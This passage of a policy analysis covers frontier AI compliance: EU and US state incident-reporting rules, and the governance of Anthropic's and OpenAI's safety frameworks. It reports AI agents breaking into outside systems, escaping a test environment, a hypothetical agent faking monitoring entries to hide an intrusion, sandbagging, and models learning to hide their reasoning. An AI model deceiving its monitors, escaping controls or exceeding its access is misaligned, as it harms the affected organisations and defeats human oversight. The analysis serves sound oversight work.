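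The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code thought this threshold would soon cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the code for about 5 to 15 companies, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the European Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

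The EU AI Act requires companies with covered models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them. According to a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the American signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

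Unlike SB 53, the chapter sets minimum standards for a framework. A signatory to the code must use methods that are at least state of the art, define tiers of risk, justify which risks it accepts and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It runs lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment before placing the model on the European market, then reports its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The chapter also assigns responsibility for risk within the company, which is discussed in the Anthropic case.

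The code also commits signatories to keeping incident records for at least five years, and descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. The five-year default suggested for California is too short for these descriptions.

Incident deadlines depend on the harm, and run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

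- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The chapter does not define how bad a breach must be to count as serious, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the code leaves unanswered. Under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet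 clear whether this will hold in practice.

### European enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far more than a state Attorney General could seek for a single violation.

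Within weeks, the AI Office used its power to demand information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. He reports that the office expected providers to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, prepared the paperwork and appointed a European representative. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026), Mills reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

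The AI Office sent further requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations that summer. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents. A company that contests the Commission's jurisdiction can still need its test logs in order within days, so the register should have a row for information requests, with a named recipient and the location of each type of record.

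How much the AI Office can check is less certain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gives businesses more time to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Before its adoption, Lawfare noted that this delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The package also widened the AI Office's role, making it the sole supervisor of a product when the same company makes both the product and the model it is built on (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI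 Regulation enters into force*, 2026). If Larkfield sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, it would therefore answer to the AI Office for both.

### The same incident under four regimes

At 10:00 on Monday 3 May 2027, an engineer at Larkfield establishes that an AI agent broke into a supplier's server over the weekend and copied customer files. The agent runs on a model that Larkfield trained with more than 10^26 operations and released in March. The agent hid the intrusion by sending false entries to Larkfield's monitoring system. Nobody was injured, and Larkfield was not running a test. Larkfield sells the model in all three states and in the EU, and has signed the code's safety chapter.

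| Regime | Reportable? | Recipient | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably, as deception that subverts monitoring | Cal OES | 18 May | Date, why the incident qualifies, short plain description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York | Probably, on the same test | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 10:00 on 6 May | Same four items as California |
| Illinois | Probably, on the same test | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 10:00 on 6 May | Date, why the incident qualifies, short plain description; the reporting form also covers internal use |
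| European Union | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 8 May | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its involvement, the company's response, recommended action by authorities |

The three state rows are uncertain because deception counts only if it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A few stolen files fall far short of that, but the acts list unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and this agent did both on a small scale. California officials reportedly considered the Hugging Face intrusion to be below the threshold, so Larkfield could reasonably disagree with its own lawyers. Reporting is still the better choice, because the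 phrase concerns what the model has shown it might do, rather than the damage so far.

Larkfield gains little by using California's extra 12 days, since New York's office may pass the report to other government bodies anyway. The European deadline falls on a Saturday, which is another reason to send everything by Thursday morning. Larkfield should write the European report first, because it contains nearly everything the state forms require, except an explanation of why the incident meets the statutory definition. Larkfield can mark facts it does not yet have as unknown.

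The state laws allow an amended report but do not require one. In Europe, if Larkfield sends the initial report on 6 May and the incident is still open, an update is due by 3 June. If Larkfield resolves the incident on 18 June, the final report, with a root-cause analysis, is due by 17 August.

Small changes in the facts alter the answers:

- **Danger to life.** If the agent also took passwords that could shut down a hospital's ventilators, Larkfield would probably have to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, by 10:00 on 4 May under all three state laws. If the intrusion had already done serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, the AI Office would need its report by 5 May.
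- **Stolen weights.** If an outsider had copied the model's weights and nobody was injured, no state would require an incident report. The EU would, within five days.
- **Deception without a break-in.** If the agent had only misled its monitors, the states might still require a report. In Europe the episode would more likely be a near miss, which the company tracks and mentions only if it relates to a serious incident.

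### One standard or four tracks

These differences make it harder to adopt the strictest rule everywhere, because no regime is strictest on every point. New York and Illinois have the shortest ordinary deadline. The EU has the longest list of contents and covers thefts that the states do not, but it probably does not cover some harmless deception that the states do.

A single standard would have to combine all of this. Larkfield would report any incident that qualifies anywhere to every regulator, within 72 hours or sooner, with the contents European law requires. Staff would learn one procedure and would not have to decide, during an incident, which law applies. The drawback is unnecessary reports. Suppose the company has eight reportable episodes in a year, two that meet only the state definition and six that meet only the European one. The single standard would produce 32 filings, counting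 Illinois as one recipient, compared with 12 under separate state and European tracks.

The 20 extra filings also carry a legal risk. The state laws exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. A report about an event that does not meet the definition may not be exempt, so a journalist could obtain, through a records request, Larkfield's description of a breach that it had no duty to report.

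A separate track for each law avoids this and makes changes easier, since an amendment to New York's law affects only the New York procedure. But it needs more staff. The four track owners would need the same engineers during the same 72 hours, and any one of them could miss a deadline. They could also send regulators different accounts of the same event. An error made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is not a prohibited false statement, but if two reports filed on the same day contradicted each other, it would be hard to show reasonable grounds.

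The best design is probably a mixture. One team investigates every incident within the shortest deadline and keeps one timeline. A lawyer then checks each incident against the shared state definition and the European one, and the company files only where a report is due. In the example above, the company would make the same 12 filings from a single set of facts.

Larkfield should also be careful about where it writes down its internal standard. If it promises in its published framework to report every incident to every regulator within 72 hours, a report that reaches Cal OES after 80 hours breaches the framework, and therefore California's law, even though the statute allows 15 days. The company can keep the faster target in an internal procedure and promise in the framework only to meet each legal deadline. Under the European code, a signatory can give the AI Office its full framework and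 publish a summary where one is needed. If a company instead publishes the full version as its framework for the states, every European promise in it becomes enforceable in California and New York.

### Keeping the register current when the law may change

Several of these duties may change before Larkfield has performed them once. The register can track such changes with three more columns: the law's status, the date someone last checked it, and the event that would change it. Incident reporting in California is "in force". Illinois's framework duty is "enacted, starts 1 January 2028". The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), a bill that would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, is "proposed". A proposed row has no deadlines, but its owner estimates how long the company would need to comply.

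Federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, would have the largest effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, so the row for a state law should stay in force until Congress pre-empts that law or a court blocks it. A company that stops filing when a lawsuit begins could have missed months of deadlines if the state wins.

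The federal bills proposed in 2026 would mostly add to the obligations a compliance programme must cover. A bill introduced by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 24 September would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. The publication Transformer reported in December 2026 that three other major proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would let the government block dangerous models but would leave stronger state laws in place. None of the three had become law by then.

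A federal law could also reduce compliance work without overriding state laws. New York, like California, may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own incident rules, although the developer must send New York copies of its federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent outside audits. The register should therefore record which state requirements a new federal duty could satisfy, and whether the company has filed the declaration that each state requires.

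The rows on the federal government's voluntary testing framework are the hardest to write. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

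Larkfield could treat early access as a voluntary row with a specific date. For its release on 24 March 2027, a full 30 days of access would start on 22 February. A second row would cover an order to withdraw a model, with a person who can switch it off the same day, a list of customers to notify and a log of the company's actions. If Larkfield changes the model before bringing it back, it must also check whether the changes are substantial enough to require a new transparency report. Until the government publishes its criteria, the owner of these rows has little to rely on except dated notes of which officials asked for what.

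## Anthropic: who owns compliance and who checks the owners

An obligation register gives every duty an owner, but it doesn't establish who can overrule that owner or who would find out if the owner missed a deadline. Anthropic answers much of this in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

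### Who decides, and who hears about it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models based on the company's risk assessments, checks major contracts against the policy and oversees its resources. The officer also receives reports of possible breaches, interprets unclear wording in the policy and proposes changes to it.

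Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its public models and from some it uses only internally. The company's experts draft it and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. According to Anthropic, the Trust can elect directors and will over time appoint a majority of the board.

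The policy sends the board:

- each approved Risk Report, with the decisions taken and the internal criticism;
- the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals;
- quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, including those that proved unfounded;
- prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk;
- proposed changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

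The board mostly receives information, and it does not have to vote on an ordinary release. Risk Reports also follow a regular schedule, so a model can reach customers months before the directors receive the report that covers it. If a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy does not require the board to see that analysis first.

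The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to argue that this addition is small, so requiring two further approvals is sensible. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role, so the two executives who want to proceed may end up deciding whether they need those approvals.

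The policy does not name the officer, an odd omission for a post meant to make one person accountable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish with the October 2024 version of the policy, according to AI Productivity. The policy does not show whether he still holds it in December 2026.

### Why there are two frameworks

Anthropic sets out its legal commitments in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from the RSP that it published in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said the framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the RSP would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definition to the compliance documents.

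The main benefit of having two documents is stability. Anthropic revised the RSP five times between late February and early July 2026. If the RSP had been its legal framework, California's law would have required a published justification for each material change, and every ambitious promise could have led to a penalty. Keeping the documents separate lets the compliance staff base their register on text that seldom changes while the safety staff experiment with the RSP.

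A voluntary document can also include goals the company might miss. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, and a lawyer would have struck such a goal from a document the Attorney General can enforce. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the goal in October 2026.

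The two documents already cover different risks and could diverge further. By July 2026 the compliance framework covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control by AI; and harmful manipulation. The RSP's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. A release team could satisfy the RSP but miss a cyber test that the law requires because the compliance framework promises it. One register should hold the promises from both documents, with a column for the source of each.

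Anthropic can also weaken its voluntary policy, the RSP, without changing the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic argued that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies, but that protection covers only the legal framework. Even there, a company can lower a commitment if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days. The RSP is stricter on timing, since Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but no outsider can enforce that rule.

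The legal separation is also incomplete. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and an Attorney General could argue that the RSP is one too. Anthropic would answer that it has designated a different document as its framework and that the RSP uses different terms. No court has ruled on this. Either way, the act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents, so the lawyers have to read the Risk Reports as well.

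### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0, from February 2026, shows how far a voluntary policy can move in one revision. The earlier versions listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections each would require. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place in time, it would pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe what replaced this:

- The pledge to pause went. Anthropic now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
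- Several demanding protections became recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves away from model weights.
- The threshold for AI that automates AI research moved. The old policy required a written safety case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold was AI able to compress two years of progress into one.
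- Risk Reports and the Roadmap were new, as was a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company also thought the old thresholds gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

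Events just before the rewrite lend some support to the second reason. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. The rewrite removed the threshold two weeks later. A critic could argue that Anthropic removed a threshold it was about to cross. Against that reading, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, even though the model had not crossed the threshold that would have required one.

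Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would alarm the public more than a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger too high but justified deployment anyway. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. If the problem is collective action, they argued, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

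Williams and Freund were less troubled than many, partly because the old pledge had never been absolute. A footnote in earlier versions let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund grew more favourable because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They seem right about candour, but customers and employees still lost a rule they could hold the company to.

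Later that year Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had done so to let safety and security measures keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.1 of the policy had stated that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. The episode counts against the claim that the company would never slow down without the pledge. A compliance officer would still want a written statement of who can end the pause and on what evidence, made before the commercial pressure to resume builds up.

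### Anthropic's roles under Commitment 8

The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, is an outside standard for judging this structure. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter defines the responsibilities in the table below and gives an example of who should hold each one. A company that follows this example is treated as having divided responsibility properly, though other arrangements can also be acceptable.

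| Responsibility | Model allocation in the code | Nearest role at Anthropic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | No named committee; ordinary releases need no vote |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with managers under them | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, team leads | Little |
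| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products | Responsible Scaling Officer, compliance staff | The officer may also lead research |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the board | Internal reviews, yearly third-party review, some outside review of Risk Reports | No named owner; the yearly review covers procedure only |

The placements are based on the RSP. Anthropic's compliance framework or internal documents may fill some of the gaps, and a European regulator would look there first.

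Oversight is the strongest row. The Trust chooses directors, a power few outside bodies have over a company, and its members don't profit from a release. Version 3.2 gave the Trust regular briefings and the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Those powers only help if the trustees use them. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report when it came out. He thought it should request one next time.

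Assurance is weaker. The RSP commits Anthropic to regular internal reviews but does not specify who conducts them or whether that person can report to the board without going through the officer. The yearly third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures and expressly excludes the quality of the results. A full external review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. In other cases, Anthropic decides whether to have one, unless the Trust requests it.

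Anthropic sometimes does more than it must. METR reviewed the automated research section of the February 2026 report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This gave assurance on substance, but only for one section. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, which may widen that assurance. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors, but its review should not count as independent assurance about the risks that Claude and its successors pose.

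### When the officer also leads research

Under the code, a person such as a head of research should be responsible for risk, because whoever directs the work can change it. The code's example allocation of responsibilities rules out having the same person monitor the work. Anthropic's officer has both duties, approving deployments and receiving reports that a deployment broke the policy. If Kaplan is still the officer, one person leads the company's science, approves the models that come out of it, interprets the rules for approving them and proposes changes to those rules.

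A test for biological-weapons capability might end two days before a launch with an ambiguous result. The policy requires a strong test, so someone has to decide whether this one was strong enough. A research leader who has spent a year on the model may honestly find the result reassuring, and nothing in the file would show that someone else might have read it differently. The pressure need not come from a superior, since a co-founder presumably also owns a large stake in the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the company filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026.

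There are still good arguments for the combined post. A chief scientist has technical judgement that most compliance officers lack. Researchers are also less likely to bypass a founder than to bypass a recently hired lawyer. A company with a weak compliance officer and a dominant research head could easily be less safe than Anthropic is now.

The RSP contains some protections against the conflict. Staff can report a breach to someone other than the officer, and the alternatives include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. A separate policy forbids retaliation. These protections all depend on an employee noticing a problem and deciding to report it, so they do little about a judgement call that looks reasonable to everyone involved.

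If a separate chief compliance officer reported to the board, the head of research would still recommend the launch after the ambiguous test, but the compliance officer would decide whether the test met the policy and could hold the release. The head of research could appeal to a board committee. The launch might be delayed by a week, but the company would have a record of the disagreement and of who resolved it. For this to work, the board rather than the chief executive has to set the compliance officer's pay and approve any dismissal. The officer also needs a few evaluators who do not work for the research team.

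Anthropic could get most of this without losing its chief scientist's judgement. The Responsible Scaling Officer could keep ownership of risk and the power to stop a release. Someone outside research would take over the other duties: interpreting the policy, receiving reports of breaches and tracking whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic would have to pay for one senior salary and a small team and accept some slower launches, a modest burden for a company of its size.

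### The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in 2024

In October 2024, when it replaced the first version of the RSP, Anthropic published the results of a check on its own compliance. It had found four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous behaviour without amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
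- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show that the model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, as the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The late evaluation is the least serious and probably the most useful to publish. Nobody outside the company would have noticed a three-day delay, so the disclosure suggests that someone did the basic work of compliance and compared the dates in the policy with those in the log.

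Three of Anthropic's four repairs changed the rule. In response to the late evaluation, the company doubled the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed testing. It rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity about the tasks, and again to acknowledge that nobody could yet measure the sixfold buffer. Its response to the missing techniques was mainly a change in the work, as it began to track such gaps. Although changing an unworkable rule can be the right repair, a board should ask whether the company would have made the same changes if it had met the deadline. The published account also gives no owner or completion date for any of the repairs, and no later check that they worked.

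If the same deadline were part of a legal framework today, disclosing that it was missed would come close to admitting a punishable violation. Candid disclosures are therefore more likely to be about the voluntary document than the legal one.

### What has come out since

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its system card described as significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 of the RSP required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how such a model changed the latest Risk Report, and gentic.news relayed an allegation that it had not done so. The rule applied only to models that the company "publicly" deployed. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes access for launch partners and more than 40 other organisations doing defensive security work, so the company has a reasonable argument that the rule did not apply. Seven weeks later, Anthropic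 revised the rule on updates about individual models in version 3.3. An officer who had recorded a definition of public deployment before the launch could have answered the allegation the same day.

The August 2026 Risk Report described a much larger gap. Anthropic runs classifiers on its more capable models to automatically block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even low-skilled attackers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

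Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. The harm may therefore have been small, but the failure of control was serious. Since October 2024, the rules had allowed lighter safeguards for trusted users only if there were also access controls and monitoring, and the monitoring was missing. Whether the failure also broke California's law, in force from January 2026, depends on what Anthropic promised about contractors in its compliance framework.

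The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, so drafting, internal criticism and approval by two executives had all failed to reveal it. METR's review covered a different section. The structure did work in one respect, because Version 3 requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one, and Anthropic described this departure in unflattering detail.

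The same report raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed several other lapses. Mowshowitz lists an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. Separately, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this partly to a failure of operational security. Mowshowitz found the report somewhat reassuring because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. But he doubted that the company's monitoring would catch a serious problem in time, since one evaluation had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times before anyone noticed.

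A monthly test would probably have exposed the contractor gap within weeks. Someone outside the research teams would send a prohibited request through every route people can use to reach a model, including contractor platforms and internal tools, and check that the filter blocks it and the log records it. The register also needs a row for every setting that can switch off a safeguard, listing its owner, the accounts that use it and an expiry date.

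## OpenAI: testing conduct against a published framework

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's lapses comes from Anthropic, but the main allegations that OpenAI broke its framework in 2026 came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that compares AI companies' safety promises with their conduct. In February it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over one model, and in September it made the same accusation over three releases. OpenAI denies both accusations, and neither appears to have led to an official public finding by early December 2026. Each dispute depends on a few sentences in a published framework, so an internal auditor could have raised the same questions before the releases.

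### February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks. A High model can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution. OpenAI could not rule out High capability because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests and had solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

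The framework requires a list of safeguards for a model with a High cyber rating, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and if it is also good at hacking, it could disable the monitoring meant to catch it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place.

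OpenAI had already said in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It explained that it meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests. The spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that makes recommendations on releases. The company said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

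The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a safeguard exists to deal with the risk described beside it, and if that risk depends on autonomy, the safeguard may too. But someone who looked up only what a High cyber rating requires would find an unconditional duty.

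An appendix to the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists arguments the company can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which OpenAI suggests supporting with tests of long-range autonomy. A lack of autonomy therefore appears to be one way to meet the requirement, and the company would make its case in a Safeguards Report, which its advisory group reviews. OpenAI would have struggled to write that report, because it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

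The evidence on autonomy was mixed. According to the system card, testers at the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking skills because it could not rule them out, but it did not assume long-range autonomy, even though it had no robust way to rule that out either.

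OpenAI had some protection in place, as it monitored internal use of its Codex models and thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the model had acted, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The practical danger may have been small, but an auditor would still have to record whether the company had done what it promised.

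Several outside readers sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project itself, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, says that a High cyber rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The "probably" gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear, but on balance the Midas Project has the better reading.

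Nolan reported that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, Fortune (2026) reported that experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguard.

### Which framework bound OpenAI before May

The Midas Project's legal claim depends on whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly that it was, so the answer has to be inferred.

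The act has required a published framework since 1 January 2026, with no grace period. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework very probably filled that role until May. METR's December 2025 survey lists it as the company's frontier safety policy. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, the company disputed what the wording meant and did not reply that the law applied to a different document. If the law did apply to a different document, OpenAI would have needed to publish that document to comply during those months, and no such document is known.

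OpenAI's framework did not fit California's act well. It reserves "severe harm" for disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The act's threshold is far lower, so an accident that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the act but would fall short of the framework's definition of severe harm. The framework also has a short passage on responding to security incidents, but nothing on identifying the critical safety incidents that the act defines. An auditor who checked the framework against the act's ten topics in January would have found gaps even before considering GPT-5.3-Codex.

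### Two frameworks with different categories

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designates it as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its European framework. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach to severe risks. Anthropic had made a similar division five months earlier.

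| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, but none for harmful manipulation |
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
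| What a level triggers | Listed safeguards for each category and level | No specific safeguards; a general promise not to deploy above acceptable risk |
| Models covered | Any deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Models within the Californian and European legal definitions |

The Preparedness Framework also has five "research categories", where OpenAI thinks the science is too immature for firm thresholds. They include long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). In the newer document, much of this falls under loss of control. A Tier 2 model in that category works about as well as an expert human on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection.

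The tiers for cyber offence and biological threats correspond closely to the ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In both areas, OpenAI describes Tier 3 in almost the same words as a Critical rating, and Tier 2 largely repeats the High rating. Loss of control has no equivalent rating, although the framework's AI self-improvement category covers part of it.

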